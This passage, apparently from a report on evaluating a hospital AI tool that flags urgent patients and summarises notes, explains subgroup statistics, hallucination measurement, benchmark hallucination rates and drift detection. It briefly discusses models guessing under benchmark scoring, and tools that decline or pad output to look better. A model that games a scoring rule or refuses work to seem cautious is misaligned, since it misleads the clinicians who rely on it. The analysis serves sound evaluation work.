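$$\hat\theta_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\hat\theta_{\text{group}} + (1-w)\,\hat\theta_{\text{overall}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

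where $\sigma$ is the standard error of the group's own estimate and $\tau$ is the typical size of true differences between groups. Suppose the tool flags 14 of the 20 urgent patients over 75 who need an interpreter. The raw sensitivity is 70%, with an interval from 48% to 85%. If overall sensitivity is 88%, $\sigma$ is about 7.3 points. With a $\tau$ of 4 points, $w$ is 0.23 and the pooled estimate is 84%.

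If the true sensitivity is 70%, pooling has hidden more than three-quarters of the problem. The estimate also depends heavily on $\tau$, and would be 76% with a $\tau$ of 10 points. With only a few groups, the data give a poor estimate of $\tau$. Some software may even estimate it as zero, which makes every group look the same.

A better model moves the estimate towards a prediction based on the group's separate characteristics. If needing an interpreter lowers sensitivity by eight points and being over 75 lowers it by two, the model would predict 78% for patients with both. With a $\tau$ of 4 points, the pooled estimate would then be 76% instead of 84%. This works well if the two disadvantages add up, but it would have failed for the teenagers in Grother's results, where the effect of sex reversed with age.

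The hospitals should publish the raw count, 14 out of 20, and have a doctor read the notes of the six missed patients. If four of those patients' notes contain the same abbreviation that interpreters use, the hospitals will have learned more than they could by modelling 20 cases.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The more groups the hospitals compare, the more likely they are to find a gap by chance. If the tool worked equally well for everyone and they ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. At that level, 120 tests would produce about six significant results by chance, one more than Yang and colleagues found.

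The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each *p*-value must be at or below 0.25%, and the number of urgent patients needed to tell 90% from 80% rises from 199 to about 379 per group. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects somewhat more differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the reported ones, which suits a long list of groups that the hospitals intend to check again.

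The gap for patients with an interpreter has a *p*-value of about 0.013. This result would pass Holm's first step if the plan had included three comparisons, where the limit is 0.017, but would fail with five, where the limit is 0.01. An operator could therefore hide a real gap by adding groups that nobody is worried about, which is another reason to keep the list short and set it in advance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons helps the hospitals avoid pursuing gaps that don't exist, but missing a real gap is more dangerous. They should apply Holm's method to the few comparisons named in the plan, publish uncorrected confidence intervals for every group, and check any other worrying result on new patients. An eight-point gap among patients with an interpreter, even if uncertain, is enough reason to grade another month of their visits.

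## Defining hallucinations and sampling for them

A triage flag is either right or wrong, but a summary can contain nine accurate statements and one invented one. The hospital group's plan allows at most 1% of statements to be hallucinations. To apply that limit, the group has to decide what counts as a hallucination, how serious each one is, and what total the percentage is calculated from.

### What counts as a hallucination

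A nurse's note might describe a 58-year-old man who has had chest pain for two hours, is allergic to penicillin and takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The tool's summary of that note could be wrong in several ways.

| Statement in the summary | What the doctor finds on checking | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "No known allergies" | The note records a penicillin allergy | Contradicts the source |
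| "The pain spreads to the left arm" | The note doesn't mention the arm | Not supported by the source |
| "Warfarin is safe to combine with aspirin" | Medical references warn of bleeding | False about the world |

The statement about the arm may be true, since the nurse could have left it out. It still counts as a hallucination, because a doctor would take it as something the patient reported. It is also hard to spot, because a doctor expects to read about left arm pain when a heart attack is possible.

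Researchers classify these errors differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or external reality. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which concern the supplied context or instructions. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues separate factuality from groundedness, which requires the supplied text to fully support the output. The unsupported statement about the arm is clearly a failure of groundedness, but it doesn't fit neatly under "intrinsic" or "extrinsic". An evaluator who adopts someone else's label should therefore also copy its definition.

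The group also needs rules for borderline statements. If the note gives a heart rate of 130 and the summary says "fast heart rate", the group counts that as supported because it is a fair inference. "Possible heart attack" is supported if the symptoms would lead a doctor to consider one, but "heart attack" is not. A false statement that the summary copies faithfully from an old record also counts, but it gets its own code because the remedy is to correct the record, and changing the tool wouldn't help.

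The plan counts omissions separately because a tool could lower its hallucination rate by leaving out information whenever a note is hard to read. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, reports both rates. Having several AI models work together lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the average omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%, so the drop in hallucinations didn't come from omitting more.

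### Grading severity

In the tool's first full month, doctors check 300 summaries containing 3,000 statements and find 15 hallucinations, a rate of 0.5%. They grade each one on a scale the group wrote beforehand.

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Would not affect care | Wrong waiting area | 6 |
| Minor | Could cause a short delay or a needless check | Pain began at eight instead of nine | 6 |
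| Major | Could change the treatment or the order in which patients are seen | Invented history of heart disease | 2 |
| Critical | Could contribute to death or lasting harm | "No known allergies" for a patient allergic to penicillin | 1 |

The doctors grade each statement as if its reader believed it. A colleague might notice the mistake, but how often that happens depends on staffing and habits, which can change while the tool stays the same. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also list the severity of harm and its likelihood as separate dimensions. The group can estimate likelihood later by checking how many of the errors someone caught.

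Published studies use similar scales. The stroke study rated harmfulness from 1 to 3. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, whose subject is closer to the hospital group's, clinicians first looked for specific kinds of incorrect content and then judged the implications for patient safety, using a modified World Health Organization classification. Such grading is still unusual. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, only one of the 30 studies in a review analysed the risks to patients.

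The single critical error is the most important finding in the table but also the least precise. One affected summary in 300 gives an exact 95% interval from about 0.01% to 1.8%, or between 3 and 740 patients a month. The plan's 1% limit applies equally to harmless and critical errors, so a tool with a rate of 0.9% would pass even if every error were critical. The group should set a separate limit for major and critical errors, and date the change to the plan.

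### What the rate is a share of

A hallucination rate can change tenfold or more with its denominator. Suppose that 60 of the 300 notes don't mention allergies, and that in three of those cases the tool states an allergy status anyway. The three errors amount to:

- 0.1% of the 3,000 statements
- 1% of the 300 summaries
- 5% of the 60 summaries for which the tool lacked the information

All of these rates are correct, and each helps with a different decision. The rate per statement is useful for comparing versions of the tool, provided their summaries are about equally long. The rate per summary is closest to what a doctor experiences. The last rate measures how the tool behaves when it should leave the fact out or say that it is missing, so the group could use it to anticipate problems at a site where nurses often don't ask about allergies.

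If each statement has a probability $p$ of being a hallucination and errors are independent, the chance that a summary of $k$ statements contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At an error rate of 0.5% per statement, a ten-statement summary has a 4.9% chance of at least one error, and a forty-statement discharge letter has an 18% chance. A vendor can also lower the rate per statement without removing any errors. If the tool added ten safe statements, such as the patient's age and time of arrival, to every ten-statement summary, the rate would halve, and doctors would have twice as much to read. The group should therefore always report the average number of statements per summary.

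### What AA-Omniscience counts

The most widely quoted hallucination rates, which the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes for its AA-Omniscience benchmark, use the narrowest of these denominators. In November 2026, the rates were 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). These figures do not mean that more than half of what the models write is false.

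Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, sort each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and define

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined or given a partial one, so correct answers don't enter the formula. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Readers can use these figures to estimate the share of all questions each model got wrong. The table uses the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for the first three models and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for the last.

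| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it fails on far fewer questions. A model with little knowledge can also get a low rate by often declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the firm's list, at 8%. Anyone choosing a model to answer questions unsupervised would also want to see the "incorrect" column.

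Even that column doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues filtered the questions for difficulty by testing them on models from many leading laboratories, and aimed for questions that only an expert could answer. The models had no documents or search tools, and their prompt included an instruction to answer only if confident, which a company's own prompt might not include. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* confirms that the current version, with 3,000 private questions, also allows no tools. The hospital tool instead restates a note it has just received. A model that rarely makes up answers about obscure facts may still misread a note, and AA-Omniscience doesn't test for that.

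These rates are easy to misread. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, presented the firm's rates from late 2025 as what users encounter in "real-world deployments". In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) itself announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, based on a fall from 92% to 51%. The newer model is better at declining questions it would get wrong, especially as accuracy also rose by four points, but a hospital couldn't infer that its summaries would contain half as many errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that in October it removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised faulty ones, so earlier rates, including September's, are not strictly comparable with later ones.

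### Does scoring encourage guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that the way developers score models is a main reason hallucinations persist. Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its error rate must be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen them often enough can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. This extends an earlier result in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

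Developers use the second stage partly to remove such errors, but some survive, and the way tests are scored may help explain why. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and even one with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. If developers select the models that do best on such tests, they will tend to select models that are good at guessing.

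Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the test's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then gains from answering only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

which simplifies to $p>t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. At 75% it costs three, although the paper gives the figure as two. They want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence on developers who compete on everything else. This has begun to happen. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' overall index, with two-thirds of that weight on accuracy and one-third on avoiding hallucinations.

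Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield replied on commercial grounds in *The Conversation* in 2025, arguing that consumers would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance and that estimating confidence properly would make each answer more expensive. Xing accepted that the balance changes where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine, so this objection has little force for high-criticality systems.

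More seriously, models may not follow the rule even when the prompt states it. In a later test by Kalai's team, four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would all have scored better by declining every question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, an added instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The threshold still had little effect when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right.

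Moon's main models had only three to eight billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest models. It also doesn't refute the claim about incentives, because developers mostly hadn't trained these models under such a rule. But it shows that a hospital can't make a tool cautious just by writing "answer only if you are 95% sure" in the prompt, and that a high refusal rate is weak evidence of good judgement.

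The argument also explains less about errors in summaries than about wrong answers to trivia questions. Kalai and colleagues mainly consider a single factual question with an "I don't know" option, and they note that searching for documents may not prevent errors that contradict the prompt. The hospital tool makes such an error when it writes "no known allergies" above a note that records an allergy, because the correct information was in its input. Wrong answers also don't all come from guessing, since a model may have learned a common misconception and repeat it with confidence.

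The hospital group can still avoid creating the same incentive itself. Paying the vendor only for including more of the required facts would reward a tool that fills gaps with likely values. The plan's separate limits on hallucinations and critical omissions discourage this, and the group can add a rule that "allergies not recorded" counts as correct when the note doesn't mention allergies.

### From a summary to a rate

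The doctors' 0.5% came from a procedure that another team could repeat next year.

They started with a random sample of 300 summaries from the month's visits. Complaints about summaries went into a separate file.

They then split each summary into statements that a person can check separately. "He takes warfarin and is allergic to penicillin" becomes two statements, each with "he" replaced by "the patient" so that it makes sense alone. The splitting needs written rules, since one doctor might count "severe central chest pain since seven" as one statement and another as four, which could change the rate per statement severalfold. Two people should first split the same 20 summaries and compare their counts. An AI model can do the splitting after that, if someone checks that it doesn't drop statements or change their meaning.

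Next, a doctor looks for evidence for each statement and records the passage that supports or contradicts it. A contradiction is quick to confirm once found, but the doctor has to read everything the tool received to establish that something is absent. For statements about the world, the doctor uses an agreed reference work and notes its edition, since medical advice changes. A failed automatic match with a stored answer isn't enough to show that a statement is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the list of accepted answers may lack a valid one.

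Measures of word overlap cannot replace this work, because statements with opposite meanings, such as "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin", can share almost all their words. The handoff study used one such measure, ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, but it also included a clinical review.

A second doctor grades the severity of each hallucination without knowing which version of the tool wrote it. To find omissions, the doctors list the critical facts in the note before reading the summary, then check whether the summary includes each one.

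Finally, the group weights the results as it does for visits, dividing the weighted number of hallucinations by the weighted number of statements. This was a simple random sample with equal weights, so the rate is 15/3,000. The report should give the rate, the counts behind it, the number of affected summaries, the severity grades, the interval, and any correction for an automated grader's errors.

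### How many to check

A small sample may contain no errors even if the system sometimes makes them. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 300 error-free responses therefore show that the rate is at most about 1%. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 1.2%.) For an error that could kill someone, 1% is a very weak guarantee. Showing with the same confidence that such errors affect at most one response in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free responses.

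If the evaluator expects to find some errors, the sample size for an interval of plus or minus $d$ is roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 independent checks.

Statements in the same summary are not independent. If the tool confuses two patients' records, it may get the age, the medicines and the history wrong together. The 15 hallucinations in the hospital's sample came from nine summaries: six had one each, one had two, one had three and one had four. So 3% of summaries contained a hallucination, less than the 4.9% that independence would imply. At an average rate of 0.5% per statement, the share of ten-statement summaries affected could range from 0.5%, if every statement in an affected summary were hallucinated, to 5%, if no summary had more than one hallucination.

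Clustering requires fewer readers but makes the estimate less precise. If the group treated the 3,000 statements as independent, the Wilson interval for the 0.5% rate would run from 0.30% to 0.82%, and the tool would meet the 1% limit. The clustered standard error is about 50% larger. This implies a design effect of 2.3, so the 3,000 statements provide about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. The interval then runs from 0.24% to 1.05%, and the tool narrowly fails.

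At the same rate, about 350 summaries would have been just enough to pass. But adding summaries until the result passes gives the tool repeated chances to pass by luck, so the group should fix a new sample size in advance. With 600 summaries, a tool whose true rate was 0.5% would pass roughly four times in five. The same design effect would raise the 3,000 checks needed to estimate a 2% rate to about 6,900, or 690 summaries. Checking a few statements in each of many summaries is better than checking every statement in a few, although the doctor spends much of the time reading the note for each summary.

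### Using a detector to choose what to check

When errors are rare, doctors spend most of their time checking summaries that have none. Two-stage sampling reduces this waste. An automatic detector first screens every summary, and the doctors then check many of those it flags and a random sample of the rest.

One kind of detector has the model summarize the same note several times and looks for statements that change between versions, on the theory that invented details vary more than real ones. Other detectors compare each statement with the note. Neither kind has to be very accurate, because the estimate comes from the doctors' grades.

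Suppose the detector screens 40,000 summaries and the doctors check 1,000 of them.

| | Summaries in the month | Summaries checked | With a hallucination | Estimated total for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 800 |
| Not suspected | 38,000 | 600 | 6 | 380 |
| Total | 40,000 | 1,000 | 166 | 1,180 |

The estimated rate is 1,180/40,000, or about 3% of summaries. The unweighted figure would be 16.6%, which is far too high. If the doctors had checked only the suspected summaries and assumed the others were sound, they would have put the rate at 2% and missed nearly a third of the affected summaries. The design gives about the same precision as checking 1,700 summaries chosen entirely at random.

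The six errors among the unsuspected summaries contribute most of the remaining uncertainty. Their exact interval corresponds to between about 140 and 820 affected summaries a month. This part of the sample is worth keeping, even though 594 of its 600 checks found no errors, because it is the only evidence of what the detector misses. For example, a detector that compares repeated answers will tend to miss an error that the model makes every time.

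Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which several AI checks automatically clear low-risk outputs and send uncertain or risky ones to clinicians. This uses clinicians' time sensibly in daily work, but for a baseline, clinicians must also review a random sample of the cleared outputs.

### Rates from the field

Several studies have counted hallucinations in realistic work, and their designs differ about as much as their results.

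*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) is the closest study to the hospital's case. A team from the clinical software company Tortus generated 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 combinations of prompts and settings. Doctors checked all 12,999 sentences in the notes and found 191 hallucinations, or 1.47%. They classed 44% of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also found an omission rate of 3.45%, calculated from the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Because the denominators differ, the two percentages don't show which problem affected more notes. Tortus has an interest in a low hallucination rate, and the 1.47% figure averages over weak prompts as well as good ones.

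Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Some vendors had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations. The researchers asked each tool 202 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general model without the legal databases. The questions included obscure points and false premises, so a lawyer's ordinary questions might produce fewer errors. The products have also changed since the tests in 2024.

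Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a hallucination rate of 17%, but Lexis+ AI performed better overall. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, such as refusals, to more than 60%. Among the complete answers, about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI were hallucinations, compared with more than two-fifths of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

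The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. That figure covers missing context, opinion presented as fact and poor sourcing as well as hallucinations, though many people have repeated it as a hallucination rate. Poor sourcing alone affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and these included outdated information as well as invented details. The journalists assessed how the assistants treated their own organisations' reporting, so they knew the material well but could hardly judge it as outsiders.

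Developers can test on prompts closer to real traffic than anyone else can. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. An automated grader with web access checked the factual claims. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, 4.5% of claims contained a minor or major error, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The two figures are close partly because the second leaves out minor errors. People who checked a sample of the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time, which is low for measuring an error rate below 5%.

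In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses 18% less likely to contain any error. It tested both models, which are now several versions old, on prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake. Such prompts are a good source of hard cases, but they are a poor guide to the average conversation, and they probably favour the newer model, because the flagged mistakes came from older ones. OpenAI published only relative reductions, so readers can't tell whether the share of false claims fell from 3% to 2% or from 30% to 20%.

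| Study | What counts as an error | Share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence that the transcript doesn't support | Sentences | 1.47% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Wrong answer or false citation | Questions | 17% to 33% for the legal tools |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Any significant problem | Answers | 45% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Claim with a minor or major error | Claims | 4.5% |
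| Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra | Wrong answer to a hard question | Questions not answered correctly | 59% |

The rates in this table were measured in different ways, so they don't rank the systems from best to worst. The notes in Asgari's study averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put an error in about 35% of notes if errors were independent. That is twice the rate per question for the better legal tools. The inputs range from ordinary conversations to questions that the evaluators chose because models fail on them. Some systems were given the source, some had to find it, and those in AA-Omniscience had to rely on memory. The graders were doctors, lawyers, journalists and other AI models, and they used different standards for what was serious.

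Even within medical summarisation, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in tasks and definitions probably explain this range at least as much as differences between models. To find out whether a rival product hallucinates less, the hospital group should run both products on the same 300 notes and have the same doctors apply the same rules without knowing which product wrote each summary.

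## Finding out what has changed: the inputs, the correct answers or the system

Suppose the hospital group repeats its measurements six months after the baseline, and the tool's estimated sensitivity has fallen from 87.8% to 82%. The group first has to rule out chance, which gets harder when it tests every month. It then has to find the cause, because the remedies differ. Retraining the tool on recent patients won't repair a faulty update, and reversing an update won't help if doctors have changed which patients they consider urgent.

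### Three causes and the evidence for each

Input drift is a change in the kinds of cases that arrive. Suppose a hospital where many patients need an interpreter joins the group, and their share of all urgent patients rises from 6% to 30%. The tool found 80% of urgent patients with an interpreter and 88.3% of the others. If those rates stay the same, overall sensitivity falls from 87.8% to 0.70 × 88.3% + 0.30 × 80%, or 85.8%. Unchanged sensitivity within each slice is evidence that input drift caused the fall. If the group weights the new results by the old mix of patients, it gets 87.8% again.

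Input drift can also leave sensitivity unchanged. If the new hospital's patients were older but the tool worked equally well at every age, the inputs would differ considerably but sensitivity would stay the same.

Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same kind of case. Suppose a new treatment lets surgeons remove clots from stroke patients much longer after the first symptoms. A patient whose symptoms began ten hours ago could once wait, but now could lose the use of an arm if treatment is delayed. The nurses write the same notes and the tool raises the same flags, so comparing old notes with new ones would not reveal the change. If the treatment makes 100 more patients a month urgent and the tool flags only 20 of them, sensitivity falls from 87.8% to 1,780/2,105, or 84.6%.

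To detect concept drift, doctors can regrade a random sample of old notes by current practice. The group should remove the dates and mix in new notes, so that the doctors can't tell which are which. If they now call more of the old patients urgent, either the correct answers have changed or the doctors have become more cautious. Asking them which guideline or treatment explains each changed grade helps to determine which has happened.

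A system change alters the output for the same input, so rerunning the fixed test set reveals it. Suppose two runs on the same day usually differ on about six of 500 flags. If a run after an update differs from the baseline on 40, the system has almost certainly changed. Average accuracy may not show this, because new errors can cancel out corrected ones.

| Cause | Mix of incoming cases | Outputs on the fixed test set | Doctors' new grades for old cases |
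|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Changes | Same | Same |
| Concept drift | Often the same | Same | Change |
| System change | Same | Change | Same |

Real cases are often less clear-cut than this. The new hospital might bring both new patients and a different template for notes, and a test set of old notes won't show how the tool handles the new template. If the last two columns show no change but sensitivity has fallen within every slice, the slices are probably too coarse and some unfamiliar kind of case is spread across them. The timing of a change also helps identify its cause. An update tends to affect every site overnight, a guideline has a starting date, and an ageing population changes the inputs over years.

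### Comparing the inputs of two periods

The group can compare incoming notes without grading any of them, so it can do this every week. For a characteristic with a few categories, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of cases in category $k$ at baseline and $q_k$ is the share now. Suppose the age mix of the hospital group's patients changes from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%.

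| Age | Baseline share | New share | Difference | ln(new/baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 40 to 69 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 and over | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

By convention, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and anything higher as a major one. These cut-offs are not based on the harm that a shift causes. Suppose 3% of the youngest patients, 5% of the middle band and 10% of the oldest are urgent. The shift in the table, which counts as stable, would then raise the number of urgent patients from 2,000 to 2,280 a month, and the doctors would notice. The index would also be 0.063 if the change were reversed and the patients became younger.

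The index also depends on the choice of categories. Splitting a band in two can raise the index but never lower it, so an analyst who uses ten age bands will tend to report more drift than one who uses three. If a band is empty in either period, the analyst can't calculate the index without merging that band with another.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bands. It works on numbers such as exact age or note length. For every value, the analyst calculates the share of cases at or below it in each period, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example, 50% of patients were under 40 at baseline and 40% are now, so the gap is at least ten percentage points. With $n$ cases in one period and $m$ in the other, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly

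$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

Sample size affects the two methods differently. Even when nothing has changed, random variation makes the index positive, by about $(B-1)(1/n+1/m)$ on average for $B$ bands and periods with $n$ and $m$ cases. With ten bands and 100 cases in each period, that average is about 0.18, which is in the "moderate" range. The fixed cut-offs therefore cause false alarms in small samples. In large samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects differences too small to matter.

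| Cases in each period | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time (three bands) | Smallest significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 6 points |
| 40,000 | 0.0003 | 1 point |

An index of 0.063 could easily arise by chance with 100 patients per period, but not with 1,000. The group should report the size of a shift with its uncertainty rather than rely on a cut-off or a *p*-value alone.

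Neither method can compare whole notes or scans. For these, analysts first turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items get similar lists. A kernel test then compares two sets of embeddings. The kernel, $k$, is a formula that scores how similar two items are, and the usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

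The first two terms are the average similarity between two old notes and between two new notes. The last contains the average similarity between an old note and a new one. If the notes haven't changed, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The analyst shuffles the notes between the two periods many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large a value chance could produce.

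In a classifier test, the analyst trains a model to tell old notes from new ones, using some of the notes, and tests it on the rest. With equal numbers of each, accuracy near 50% means the model found no difference. To beat chance at the 5% level, it needs accuracy of about 56% on 200 test notes, but only 50.6% on 20,000. The classifier can also help explain a shift, for instance if it relies on a phrase from a new template, but it may succeed by using something trivial, such as a date in the text.

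### How well drift signals predict worse performance

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a three-site Canadian hospital system. They ran a model that detects 14 findings, then checked for drift by applying a kernel test to the model's outputs combined with embeddings of the images. The test detected the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay, although the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, hardly changed.

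This is good evidence that inputs can drift without a visible loss of accuracy, but not that the model was safe. Covid-19 was not one of its 14 findings, so AUROC could not reflect failures to recognise the new disease. Software extracted the reference answers from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect such automatic labels.

They then created artificial shifts by adding patients of one type. The combined test detected extra patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up 5% of the sample, but detected extra patients over 65 only when they made up 30%. They could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each period, the test detected a 40% enrichment with male patients, but with 500 images it detected no enrichment with men at all. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical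 Image Analysis* (2024) also reports that the number of shifted images strongly affects how accurately these methods detect a shift.

A test can also raise an alarm about a real change that doesn't affect the system's outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two public X-ray models. Each model converts an image into an internal list of numbers, which its last layer turns into 18 outputs. The researchers altered the internal numbers only in directions that have no effect on those outputs. A kernel test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a kernel test on the outputs never raised one.

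The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. The internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. They then checked which signals could predict how much the Brier score of the stated probabilities would worsen. Three signals based on the models' outputs beat both of the study's simple comparison guesses, but signals based on the internal numbers or the raw pixels did not. An internal signal best predicted losses in AUROC, however, so a hospital can't rely on one drift measure to detect every kind of performance loss.

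Neither model met the study's own quality threshold, and the altered images were artificial. Two better models gave the same result when the researchers changed only the ignored directions. This makes the main finding fairly secure, but the ranking of the signals is less certain.

Studies of clinical prediction models over longer periods suggest monitoring calibration as well as ranking. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. All seven ranked patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Davis and colleagues linked this mainly to changes in how often the injury occurred. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem, because AUROC measures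 ranking and not whether the predicted probabilities are too high.

There is little evidence about monitoring tools in everyday use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence consisted of vendors' claims and other material from outside academic journals.

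*Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes three US Food and Drug Administration projects on this problem for medical devices: detecting inputs unlike those a model has seen, monitoring drift together with performance, and evaluating models across several hospitals. It gives no results and recommends no thresholds, so a hospital still has to set its own. The hospital group can reasonably respond to a drift alarm by grading new cases sooner, but the lack of an alarm doesn't justify ending the grading.

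### Estimating accuracy without new reference answers

Reference answers can take months to arrive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the inputs and outputs alone. One method uses the tool's own probabilities. If $c_i$ is the probability that patient $i$ is urgent, corrected for any miscalibration at baseline, then

$$\text{estimated sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{flagged}} c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

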